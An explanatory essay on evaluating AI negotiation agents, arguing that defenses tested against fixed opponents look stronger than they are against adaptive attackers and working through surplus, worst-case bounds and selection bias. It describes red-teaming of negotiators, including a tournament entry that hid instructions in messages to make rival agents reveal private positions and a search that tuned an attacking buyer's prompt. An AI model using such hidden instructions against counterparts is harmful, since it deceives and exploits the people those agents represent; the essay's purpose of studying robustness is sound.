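# Why negotiation defenses tested against fixed opponents overstate robustness

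## AI negotiators, their defenses, and two kinds of test

A defense that protects an AI negotiator from opponents chosen in advance may fail against an opponent that studies the defense. An AI negotiator is a program, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that bargains over the terms of a deal for a person or a company. The other side profits from every concession it wins, whether by honest bargaining or trickery, so developers try to make their negotiators harder to manipulate. Any change made for that purpose is a defense, and a negotiator that has been given one is hardened. To test a defense, developers usually have the hardened negotiator bargain with a group of test opponents and add up what it earns.

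### How a language model bargains over a price

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical negotiation between AI agents. A buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over one product from a list of 100 real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both have the retail price, but only the seller has the wholesale cost and only the buyer has the budget. Each agent is an ordinary language model with a prompt, or written instructions, that describes the product and sets a goal (the lowest price, or the highest profit), a constraint (stay within budget, or never sell below cost) and some rules of conduct. One rule is that the buyer should not reveal its budget unless it has to. The buyer makes the first offer, and the two agents then write messages in turn. A separate model records the current offer and classifies the buyer's response as accepting, refusing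 or continuing to negotiate. Thirty rounds without agreement count as a refusal.

An agent's constraint is only a sentence in its prompt, and nothing in this setup forces the agent to respect it. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a plain-language account of the same experiments, describes a buyer's agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000 and closed the deal at $900. Zhu and colleagues also saw sellers agree to prices below wholesale cost. The agents made these mistakes with ordinary counterparts, before any attacker had tried to cause them.

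Some later designs separate talk from commitment. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each turn contains private reasoning, a message and a formal move, such as an offer at a stated price, an acceptance or an exit. The software removes the reasoning before the other side sees the turn. Only the formal move is binding, and a few lines of conventional code can check it.

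Companies already use such agents for real purchases. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that the resulting terms are binding. Pactum, a vendor, says it has more than 50 large corporate customers, including Walmart and Honeywell, and $55 billion of spending under management. Consumer use is at an earlier stage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold 69 employees' belongings, closing 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 without human approval.

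Anthropic did not make that market especially adversarial, and it named manipulation of agents as a concern for markets that are more so. A side experiment gives some reason to take the concern seriously. In parallel runs of the market, some employees had a weaker model bargaining for them. They got worse prices but rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale). So a company cannot count on its users to notice when their agent is getting them worse prices.

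Other findings suggest weaknesses that a manipulator could exploit. In December, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarized tests by the software company Salesforce in which seller agents that learned the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers that knew nothing of them, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The informed sellers used what they knew to please the buyer and asked for too little in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers, more than on what each side valued. In an international competition of over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, described by MIT Sloan, one of the strongest entries put disguised instructions in its messages and got opposing agents to disclose their private positions.

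### Reservation price, outside option and surplus

In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over a day's rental of a computer chip. The rental costs the seller 40 to provide and is worth 80 to the buyer. If they fail to agree, each side gets zero.

What a party gets without a deal is its outside option. The worst price it would still accept is its reservation price, here 40 for the seller and 80 for the buyer. A party's surplus is how much better the deal is for it than the outside option. At a price *p*:

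seller's surplus = *p* − 40

buyer's surplus = 80 − *p*

The two surpluses always add up to 40, so bargaining over the price only divides a fixed sum. A price of 60 gives each side 20. At 45 the seller keeps 5 and the buyer 35, which is a poor deal for the seller but still better than none. At 30 the seller's surplus is −10, and it should have walked away. So whenever the buyer's surplus exceeds 40, the seller has accepted something worse than no deal, and an observer can tell this from the price alone, without judging whether the buyer's messages were deceptive.

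The seller's reservation price equals its cost only because its outside option is zero. If another customer were willing to pay 55, the reservation price would be 55, and selling at 50 would earn the seller 5 less than it could have, even though the sale covers its cost. Most experiments avoid this complication.

### The main kinds of defense

The simplest defense is a cautionary prompt, which warns the agent to keep its limits secret or to distrust messages that claim official authority. A second defense adds rules drawn from past failures. Wang and colleagues collected the episodes in which an agent had lost the most, had the model summarize its mistakes in a short list of notes, and placed the notes before the original prompt. A third defense, training against opponents, changes the model rather than its instructions. Liu and colleagues had a buyer bargain over hundreds of products with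 one consistent seller and rewarded it according to the share of the available surplus it captured. Finally, a developer can enforce limits outside the model by using code to block forbidden moves or by requiring a person's approval.

Unlike the other defenses, limits outside the model work regardless of what the buyer writes. If a program rejects every sale below 40, the seller in the example cannot end up with a negative surplus, provided that the code works and 40 is the right number. But the same program allows a sale at 41, where the buyer takes 39 of the 40 in available surplus. Only prompts, rules and training protect the seller's share above the floor, and they all depend on how a language model responds to language. These defenses need testing because nobody can list in advance everything a counterpart might write.

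An imperfect negotiating agent poses little risk as long as it can't agree to more than the supplier first asked. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a startup whose agents do purchasing for large firms, put the risk at nearly zero in an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. He argued that many firms never haggle over purchases below $50,000 anyway and that some negotiation is better than none. But if the agent can go above the supplier's first price, a supplier could talk it into paying more or buying costly extras, and the firm would do worse than if a clerk had simply paid the bill.

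Lio's own practice is more careful than the argument. At first, a person approves every round. As customers come to trust the agent, they raise its spending limit from a few thousand dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands. But that trust comes largely from dealings with suppliers who have had little time or reason to study the agent, and suppliers have more reason to study it as the limit rises.

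### Fixed opponents and adaptive attackers

An agent's policy is the rule, written or implicit, that determines its next move from what it has seen so far. A fixed opponent is a test counterpart whose policy the testers set before the test and keep the same when the defense changes. An adaptive attacker changes its strategy to suit the defense it faces, using knowledge of that defense or feedback from earlier attempts.

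A fixed opponent can vary its replies, but the rule that produces them stays the same when the developer changes the defense. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against sellers that begged, sellers that threw insults and sellers that refused to budge, and they made each of these by rewriting the seller's prompt. The insulting seller responds to every message from the buyer, so its conversations can differ, and it may grow angrier or give way depending on what it reads. It is still fixed, because a hardened buyer would face the same model running on the same prompt, even though the buyer's new messages would draw different replies.

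By this standard, an opponent can be new to the agent or very strong and still be fixed. Liu and colleagues report that their buyer also did well against sellers that were stronger than its training partner and that it had never faced in training. This is evidence that the buyer's skill carries over to new opponents, but nobody chose those sellers by looking for what this buyer handles badly. A hostile opponent can also be fixed. The competition entry with the disguised instructions was an attacker, but its trick exploited a weakness that many AI agents share and was not tailored to any one agent's defense. A developer who knew of the trick could block it but would learn little about the next one.

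An adaptive attacker that can read the defense's text can look for tactics the text doesn't forbid. One that can't read it can try many approaches and vary the most successful. Wang and colleagues built the second kind, a language model whose instructions an automatic search rewrote over several rounds, keeping the versions that earned most from the target. In the chip-rental game, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the seller, the buyer's mean surplus rose from 17.85 before the search to 36.75 after it. The seller, the rules of the game and the model behind the buyer stayed the same. An even split would give the buyer 20, so the first figure alone suggests that the seller can resist the buyer's tactics, but the second leaves the seller with at most a few units.

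Whether an attack is adaptive also depends on which defense it is used against. The attacker's search produces a set of instructions saved in a file. If the developer adds a rule against exactly those instructions and runs them again, the attack is a fixed opponent for the new agent, because nobody has searched since the rule was added. This is a replay test, and it shows whether the developer has fixed the known fault. People can easily mistake it for a broader test because the attack was adaptive toward the old agent.

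If an agent loses badly to a fixed opponent, it has a weakness, and no further search is needed to establish that. But good results against fixed opponents don't show that the agent will do well against a counterpart that is free to choose its strategy. Such a counterpart will usually look for a better strategy than the test opponents used, and it can always copy one of theirs if it finds nothing better.

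### Why the attacker should know the design

A defense can reasonably be tested against someone who has studied it, even though most counterparts have not. Cryptographers long ago faced the same objection that such a test is unfair. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed this as "the enemy knows the system." *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which a cipher's security must rest on the choice of key alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

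Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the principle to language models. They argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, since otherwise it measures the limits of the attacker and not the strength of the defense. (On that assumption they broke twelve published defenses, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their original tests.)

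The principle fits negotiators rather well. A supplier that faces a commercial negotiating agent may be able to buy the same product, because the vendor wants as many customers as it can get. If not, it can often rent the underlying model. Wang and colleagues reached all six of the models they attacked through a public commercial service. With its own copy, the supplier can rehearse as often as it likes with no deal at stake. It can also learn from real negotiations if it sells to the same customer every month, because it faces the same agent each time. The agent does not flag familiar questions unless someone has built it to.

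The reservation price is the nearest thing in bargaining to a cipher's key, since it is secret, short and different for each deal. By this analogy, a sound defense should hold up when the counterpart knows the prompt, the rules and the training method but not that number. The analogy is imperfect because a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key, however often it is used, while a negotiator reveals a little about its reservation price with every offer it makes or declines. If anything, this makes the negotiator's position harder.

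Studying an agent costs money, so it isn't worthwhile for small, one-off deals between private individuals. It is more likely to be worthwhile when the agent is a product with dozens of corporate customers, because the attacker pays for the search only once and a weakness in the shared part of the product may work against all of them. Keeping the prompt confidential helps less than one might hope. The attacker that Wang and colleagues built never saw the seller's instructions, and the search that improved it used only the profit from each round of play.

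## Average surplus and worst-case surplus

A test against fixed opponents yields an average, whereas a counterpart that studies the defense pushes the result toward a minimum. Let π be the negotiator's policy and φ a counterpart's, and let *U*(π, φ) be the surplus the negotiator can expect when the two meet. It is an expected value because a language model's replies vary, so the same pair can settle on different prices in different runs. If a developer tests the negotiator against *n* opponents, φ₁ to φₙ, then

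average surplus = [*U*(π, φ₁) + … + *U*(π, φₙ)] / *n*

A worst case has to refer to a stated class of counterparts, Φ, such as every buyer that sends no more than ten messages:

worst-case surplus = the minimum of *U*(π, φ) over every φ in Φ

When the test opponents all belong to Φ, their average surplus, weighted or not, is at least the minimum surplus over Φ, because each opponent's surplus is at least that minimum. The two figures are equal only if every test opponent does as much damage as the worst member of Φ, which is unlikely when a developer has chosen the opponents for variety.

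The inequality is guaranteed only when every test buyer belongs to Φ. Suppose Φ contains only buyers that try to make a profit, and the developer adds a test buyer that never agrees to anything. That buyer is outside Φ, and the zeros it produces can pull the average below the minimum. The average can also fall below the minimum by chance in a short test, because the inequality applies to expected values, not to the scores from a few dozen runs.

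*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical test of average surplus. In it, 13 language models bargained over prices in 1,800 episodes each, against counterparts whose moves came from a program. The program had six versions, including an adversarial one that bargained hard and wrote messages meant to apply pressure. Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available surplus on average and GPT-4o-mini 19%. Most models earned least against the adversarial version, but that version was also a fixed opponent, with the same settings for every model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the best possible play against their counterparts, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% of that ceiling. A worst-case test would instead need the best possible play against the model, which is much harder to calculate because a language model's policy is not a short list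 of formulas.

### What a search can establish

Nobody can try every counterpart that a language model might meet. A tester can only find some particular attacker φ′ in Φ and measure how the negotiator does against it. Since the minimum over a class is no higher than the value for any one member,

worst-case surplus ≤ *U*(π, φ′)

If the most damaging attack in a search leaves a seller with a surplus of 15, the true worst case is 15 or lower, and could be 14 or −30. A longer search can lower the figure but can't raise it, so the worst surplus found is only an upper bound on the true worst case. Guaranteeing a minimum surplus requires another method, such as a mathematical proof, a check of every possible strategy, or code that blocks bad deals.

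Testers usually can't know how much a search misses, but in a few cases the true answer is known. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked poker players so simple that a perfect opponent's winnings can be calculated exactly. Against a player that calls every bet, their trained attacker won 1.61 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game, only 69% of what a perfect opponent would win. An older search method, built on poker rules of thumb, achieved 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the older method achieved 65% and the trained attacker 99%. A tester with only one of these methods could have missed about a third of the weakness in a player that amateurs can beat, without any sign of it in the results.

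### Defining a worst case in bargaining

In zero-sum games such as poker and chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent that earns the most against a policy also hurts it most, and "worst case" has an obvious meaning. Bargaining is not zero-sum. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) describe it as partly cooperative, because both sides want a deal, and partly competitive, because they want to move the price in opposite directions. A counterpart can therefore hurt both the negotiator and itself by refusing every offer, which leaves both sides with zero.

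The minimum surplus over all possible opponents is nearly useless for comparing sellers. Some buyer could always refuse everything, so no seller can have a worst case above zero. Every seller that never sells below cost therefore scores zero, whether it bargains well or takes the first offer of 41. Only sellers that some buyer can talk into a loss get a different score, which is negative. Timbers and colleagues noticed a similar defect in chess, where a strong program with one losing line of play is as exploitable, by the usual measure, as a program that always resigns.

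A more useful class leaves out counterparts that cause harm at their own expense. Let *V*(π, φ) be the counterpart's surplus. Wang and colleagues define their attacker as the policy φ* that makes *V*(π, φ) as large as possible, and the negotiator's surplus against that attacker, *U*(π, φ*), is the figure a developer would want to know. A deal in their chip-rental game is worth 40 in total, so if the two sides reach one with probability *q*, then

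*U*(π, φ) + *V*(π, φ) = 40*q*

A buyer that refuses every offer earns nothing, so it can no longer be the worst case. Among buyers that always close the deal, the one that earns the most leaves the seller with the least, as in a zero-sum game.

The equation also limits what the seller can keep when the attacking buyer's mean surplus is *V*. Since *q* is at most 1, the seller keeps at most 40 − *V* on average. GPT-5.2 did best of the six sellers, keeping a few units at most. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the buyer's mean surplus after the search was 60.26, so that seller lost at least 20.26 per negotiation. Five of the six sellers had a negative average surplus, although the one closest to zero, Kimi-K2's at −0.5 or lower, is within sampling error of zero.

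Game theorists often prefer exploitability, which compares a best response with some reference outcome. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, averaged over the players. It is zero exactly when no player can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The paper uses this measure because testing against fixed or simple opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' flaws but are easy to exploit themselves.

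Bargaining theory doesn't always predict a single outcome that can serve as a reference. If each side knows what the deal is worth to the other and how costly delay is to both, the theory predicts a specific price, and Deng and colleagues found that their agents' prices followed the predicted pattern. When the values are private, a prediction needs further assumptions about what each side believes. A tester can still use an even split as the reference, provided they state this in the report. A buyer that takes 36 of the 40 units has gained 16 more than the even split would give it.

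An evaluation needs to count separately how often an agent accepts a deal worse than walking away, because neither average surplus nor surplus against a profit-maximizing counterpart shows this. In tests by Liu and colleagues where the seller begged for a quick deal, training cut the rate at which the buyer exceeded its budget from 7.81% to 0.20%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 captured the largest share of surplus per completed deal, 72%, but committed serious violations, which include crossing its own reservation price, in 1.33% of episodes. GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest bargainer, committed none. Both sets of figures come from fixed opponents, so an attacker who looked for the conditions that trigger such mistakes could produce them more often.

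### A seller that concedes and a seller that doesn't

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A seller with a cost of 40 has ten rounds in which to make a sale, and in round *t* it asks

price = 80 − 36(*t*/10)⁵

The price hardly moves at first and is still 78.88 in round 5. It then falls to 73.95 in round 7, 68.20 in round 8, 58.74 in round 9 and 44 in round 10. The developer tests this seller against three scripted buyers, which accept the first price at or below 75, 70 and 65, respectively. A fourth buyer values the item at 80 and knows the schedule. It can buy in any of the ten rounds or not at all, and it earns most by waiting until round 10 and paying 44. A rival seller asks 60 in every round.

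| Buyer | Price from the conceding seller | Conceding seller's surplus | Fixed-price seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 75 or less | 73.95 | 33.95 | 20 |
| Accepts 70 or less | 68.20 | 28.20 | 20 |
| Accepts 65 or less | 58.74 | 18.74 | 20 |
| **Average of these three** | 66.97 | 26.97 | 20 |
| Knows the schedule | 44.00 | 4.00 | 20 |

The conceding seller wins by 7 points against scripted buyers but loses by 16 against the buyer that knows the schedule, so the sellers' ranking reverses between the two tests. A surplus of 4 is the exact worst case, not just a bound, among profit-maximizing buyers who value the item at 80, because such a buyer has only eleven options and all of them can be checked. The buyer that knows the schedule only waits, without lying or applying pressure, so a prompt that warned the seller about manipulation would make no difference.

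Adding the informed buyer to the test set would not correct the ranking. With it as a fourth opponent, the conceding seller's average falls to 21.2, which is still above 20. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore discover the weakness, include it in the test and still choose the conceding seller. That choice would be right if fewer than about 30% of real buyers knew the schedule. The conceding seller's lowest score against the scripted buyers, 18.74, does put it behind, but that score is almost 15 points higher than its result against the informed buyer.

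Sellers of this kind have a long history in research on automated negotiation. The schedule is a special case of the time-dependent tactics in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, a 1998 paper that drew on a project to automate British Telecom's price quotes for customers. For a seller that opens at its highest price, their formula is

price = lowest + (highest − lowest) × [1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)]

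where *T* is the deadline and β sets the timing of the concessions. A seller with β below 1 holds firm until late, and one with β above 1 gives way early. The example uses prices from 44 to 80, ten rounds and β = 0.2.

This version is harsher than the original because its price range of 36 makes waiting far more rewarding than Faratin and colleagues intended. They assumed that a seller that concedes late has only a narrow range of prices, so that its last offer is close to its first. It is milder in another respect, because their sellers concede all the way to the reservation price, which would be 40 here and would leave the seller no surplus against a patient buyer. They evaluated each tactic by having one agent use it against opponents that used a range of other tactics, so they also tested against fixed opponents.

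### What the fixed price gives up

The fixed-price seller gets its 20 only if buyers believe the price will not move. A buyer that expects a discount in round 10 will wait for it, whatever the seller has announced. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, point out that buyers might doubt the announcement because a vendor does best by calling the price firm and then giving way when it would otherwise lose the sale. For an AI seller, code that rejects every price except 60 is better evidence of commitment than an instruction in the prompt, if the buyer can find out that the code is there.

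Even a credible fixed price of 60 loses every buyer who values the item at less than that. The conceding seller would sell to a buyer who values it at 55 in the last round and make 4, while the fixed-price seller would make nothing. The table doesn't show this loss because its informed buyer values the item at 80 and its scripted buyers all accept 60.

If buyers' values are spread evenly between 40 and 80, a fixed price of 60 sells to half of them at an average surplus of 20, or 10 per buyer overall. If every buyer knows the conceding seller's schedule and waits for its lowest price of 44, that seller sells to 90% of buyers but earns a surplus of only 4 on each sale, or 3.6 per buyer overall. The fixed price therefore still earns much more in this case, although it turns away half the buyers.

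Haggling can recover some lost sales and still lower the seller's average surplus. Suppose the seller asks 60 and, if the buyer refuses, flips a coin to decide whether to offer 50 or end the negotiation. Buyers with values between 50 and 60, who would have left, now buy half the time. A buyer with a value of 80 still accepts 60, because it gains 20 by accepting and only 15 on average by refusing. But a buyer with a value of 65 gains 5 by accepting and 7.5 on average by refusing, so it refuses a price it would otherwise have paid, as does every buyer with a value between 60 and 70. The seller's average surplus falls from 10 to 7.5.

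Riley and Zeckhauser proved that this happens in general. Any haggling strategy gives each type of buyer some probability of getting the item, and that probability can't fall as the buyer's value rises. The seller's expected profit is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is highest when each one is either zero or one, with a single cutoff between them. A fixed price achieves this. The proof assumes that the seller can commit credibly, that buyers are risk-neutral and lose nothing by waiting, and that every buyer learns the seller's strategy and responds optimally. The theorem therefore applies to adaptive counterparts, so it doesn't conflict with the conceding seller's success against scripts.

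Another advantage of a fixed price is that the buyer gains nothing by studying the seller. The buyer should accept if the item is worth more than the price and refuse if it isn't, whatever else they know about the seller. Economists call this a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the other side does. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that essentially the only way to give both buyer and seller a dominant strategy is to post a price in advance and trade only if both agree to it. Under other rules, at least one side's best move depends on what the other does, so information about the other side can be valuable.

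That guarantee reduces the two sides' combined gains, since a posted price blocks some trades that would benefit both. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) constructed a bargaining rule with higher expected gains from trade than any posted price. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which covers only rules under which the seller receives everything the buyer pays.

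### Choosing the best-looking defense

The measured average surplus of a chosen defense tends to overstate even its true average. Developers usually try several prompts or training runs and keep the one that scores best, and the best score usually reflects luck as well as quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this effect for decisions of all kinds.

Suppose ten defenses are equally good and each test score contains random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from that paper showing that the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. The winning defense therefore looks about 4.6 points better than it is, and a developer may credit the difference to the wording of the prompt. An error of 3 points is realistic for small tests. Wang and colleagues'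 confidence intervals for scores based on 20 negotiations imply standard errors from almost zero to more than 6 points.

The defense with the highest score may not be the one that is truly best. Its score is at least as high as the best defense's score, and its true quality is no higher than the best defense's. Its overestimate, meaning its score minus its true quality, is therefore at least as large as the error in the best defense's score. If the test is unbiased, that error averages zero, so the top scorer's overestimate averages zero or more.

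This effect is largest when the defenses are equally good, because luck alone then decides the winner. Real differences reduce it, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raises the overestimate for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. If the true scores of three defenses were spaced 3 points apart, the winner would still look 1.6 points better than it is. The effect also shrinks if the same chance events affect every score, so it helps to run all the defenses on identical episodes, as Zhang and colleagues did with their models.

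The same bias can affect much larger comparisons of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points.

A developer can remove the bias by running the chosen defense again in fresh episodes and reporting only the new score, but that score will still be an average over the same opponents. If the conceding seller had been the chosen defense, its average score in fresh episodes with the three scripted buyers would be 26.97 every time.

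Selection can mislead an attacker too. The best-scoring of many attacks in a noisy search was probably also lucky, so its score during the search makes the defense look worse than it is. The upper bound on the worst case is trustworthy only if it comes from new runs of the chosen attack, so Wang and colleagues ran 20 further negotiations. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a similar precaution in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. The study used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it. Against six models, the opponent earned between 15.9% and 56.2% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomizer, the opponent's gain against one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, was −1.5%, with a margin of error that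 included zero, so any apparent pattern in the first half of its replies did not help against the second half.

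## What tests against fixed opponents measure

A test against fixed opponents measures what an agent earns from those opponents. How much testers can infer about other opponents depends on how they built or chose the ones in the test and what they kept the same across negotiations. The opponents are usually formulas for making offers, language models with or without an assigned persona, or agents that other people have built.

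### Scripted concession rules

A scripted opponent calculates its offers from a formula, as the conceding seller did in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues used more elaborate formulas for the counterparts in TERMS-Bench. In each round, a simulated seller lowers its price by a fraction of the gap between its last offer and its reservation price. If the last offer was 80, the reservation price is 40 and the fraction is a quarter, the next two offers are 70 and 62.50, apart from some random noise. The fraction depends on the seller's urgency, its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and how much the agent has recently conceded. A language model then puts the offer into words.

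Because the formula never changes, a tester can repeat a negotiation and know why the counterpart moved as it did. But the test reveals a weakness only if the formula can produce the moves that exploit it. TERMS-Bench doesn't let either side go back on an earlier offer, so it can't show how a buyer would react if a seller that had come down to 60 went back up to 70 just before the deadline. The program also chooses the price before the wording, so no counterpart plans the two together. A real manipulator might do so, for example by presenting a discount it had always intended to give as a painful last concession.

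### Prompted personas

A persona takes less work to create than a formula because the tester only adds a few sentences to a language model's prompt, and the model generates the dialogue of a stubborn or desperate seller. The prompt then stays the same for every agent. The six hand-designed manipulations in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft, also stay the same for every agent.

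Liu and colleagues' experiment shows what such a test can establish. They trained a buyer on 802 real product listings and tested it on 128 others. Buyer and seller started as copies of the same model, Qwen3-30B, and only the buyer changed during training. Each side could send six messages. Software intercepted any move that broke the seller's cost limit, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from the seller's mistakes.

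For a deal at price *p*, with a budget of *B* for the buyer and a cost of *C* for the seller, the buyer's reward was

reward = (*B* − *p*) / |*B* − *C*|

When the budget is above the cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 1 for buying at cost to 0 for spending the whole budget. When the budget is below the cost, any deal earns a negative reward. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

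Training took 60 rounds and about 30,000 negotiations. The buyer first learned to open very low, and many negotiations failed at first because the seller wouldn't accept its prices. It then learned to keep the seller talking, and the share of possible deals it closed recovered to about 90%. In one test, it had $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50 and paid $56. After training, it opened at $10 and got the cologne for $30 after saying it could go no higher.

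The table gives the average rewards against the three personas and against GPT-5.4, the stronger seller that the buyer had never played against. GPT-5.4 used a high level of reasoning in both roles.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no persona | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-30B, begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-30B, insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
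| Qwen3-30B, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, no persona | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |

GPT-5.4's scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers are higher in the paper's appendix, at 0.227 and 0.026, but the trained buyer scores well above GPT-5.4 on either set of figures.

These results are good evidence that the buyer's skill transfers. It was not trained against any of the personas, yet it kept about 90% of its usual reward against the begging seller and 65% against the insulting one. Its success is unlikely to come entirely from learning the habits of Qwen3-30B, the model behind all three personas. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more. The trained buyer closed fewer deals against that seller than GPT-5.4 did (75% compared with 91%), so its lead came from better prices.

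Against the unyielding seller, the trained buyer still closed 40% of the possible deals, compared with about 7% for GPT-5.4, but on far worse terms than it usually got. So this buyer often pays more when a seller refuses to move. Liu and colleagues did not test a seller optimized against this buyer. Such a seller could try different timings and wordings for its refusal, and it might find a version that makes the buyer pay even more.

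The reward is another reason to examine the last turn, when any price below the budget earns the buyer more than walking away does. Training therefore favors accepting a poor offer at that point. A seller that held out until then and asked for slightly less than the budget might well get that price. It is unknown whether this buyer would accept, and testing it against a persona chosen for its tone does little to show whether it would.

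### A frozen language model

Testers can also use a general-purpose model without a persona, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, and keep the model, prompt and settings the same throughout. Such an opponent reacts to what the agent writes and can make unscripted moves. But it can't reveal weaknesses that its usual behavior doesn't trigger, and testers may not know what that behavior is.

A tournament between five models shows how much a test result can depend on the choice of opponent. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had each model bargain as buyer and as seller against all five, including itself, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the buyer's reservation price was below the seller's, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. When the buyer was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, GPT-4.1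 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. It never did so with the other four buyers, so its average across all five was 2.3%. A tester who had only those four buyers would have run 800 such negotiations without seeing the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss to o3 in 9.5% of cases and never to any other buyer.

Nobody had tuned o3 to attack these sellers. It ran on the same instructions as the other buyers but conceded more slowly, which may have been enough to expose the sellers' weakness. The tournament therefore shows that a fixed opponent can expose a serious weakness that a slightly different set of opponents can miss.

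A frozen model can also be used as a training partner, and its habits may then shape the agent. In a second experiment, Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practiced against GPT-4.1. Keeping GPT-4.1 fixed meant that the same behavior would earn similar rewards throughout training, and it avoided the risk of two learning agents drifting together into a useless pattern. But Bergemann and colleagues warn that a single fixed opponent may teach strategies that work only against that opponent, and suggest training against a varied population instead.

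Bergemann and colleagues' results only weakly support this warning. After training against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model was tested as a seller in cases where no good deal existed. It accepted losing deals in 4.0% of these cases against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini, which it had not trained against. Before training, the rate was 4.0% against both. But the two rates after training correspond to 16 and 26 bad deals out of 400, a difference that could be due to chance, and the larger model's rate never exceeded 0.25%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the bad deals mainly to the reward, because its surplus component was zero both for walking away and for selling at a loss.

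What the models learned by imitation carried over to the new opponent. After imitation training, the smaller model as buyer captured 41% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1 and 36% with o3-mini, up from 22% and 11%. Practice against GPT-4.1 then brought both figures back to about their starting levels.

Most tests with frozen models also start each negotiation from scratch. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers trying to improve language-model negotiators have mainly looked for a single policy that does well in one negotiation, rather than one that adapts over repeated negotiations. Because the counterpart remembers nothing between negotiations, these tests can't measure what a regular supplier would learn about the agent.

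### Pools of submitted agents

A tournament brings together strategies that no single tester would have thought of. In the MIT-led competition that produced the entry with disguised instructions, participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. They refined these prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The final agents then bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament, and the entries did not change once it began.

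Warm agents generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, largely because their counterparts were less likely to walk away. That advantage depends on how the other side responds to bad treatment. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, points out that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even with a rude counterpart. A ruthless agent with the same prompt could therefore rank higher in a pool of agents that rarely walk away.

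An entry's rank can depend strongly on the pool of opponents. Suppose each negotiation divides 40 units of surplus. An entry that uses disguised instructions gets 30 from agents that obey them and 15 from the rest, while an honest entry gets 20 from everyone. The first entry ranks higher only if more than a third of the pool obeys.

The pool can also hide an agent's weakness. If one counterpart in a hundred uses a trick that takes an extra 10 units from the agent, the agent's average surplus falls by only 0.1 units. Entrants also have little reason to study any one agent, because their score depends on how they do against the whole field. Even a large pool with inventive entrants may therefore contain no attack designed for the agent a developer wants to test.

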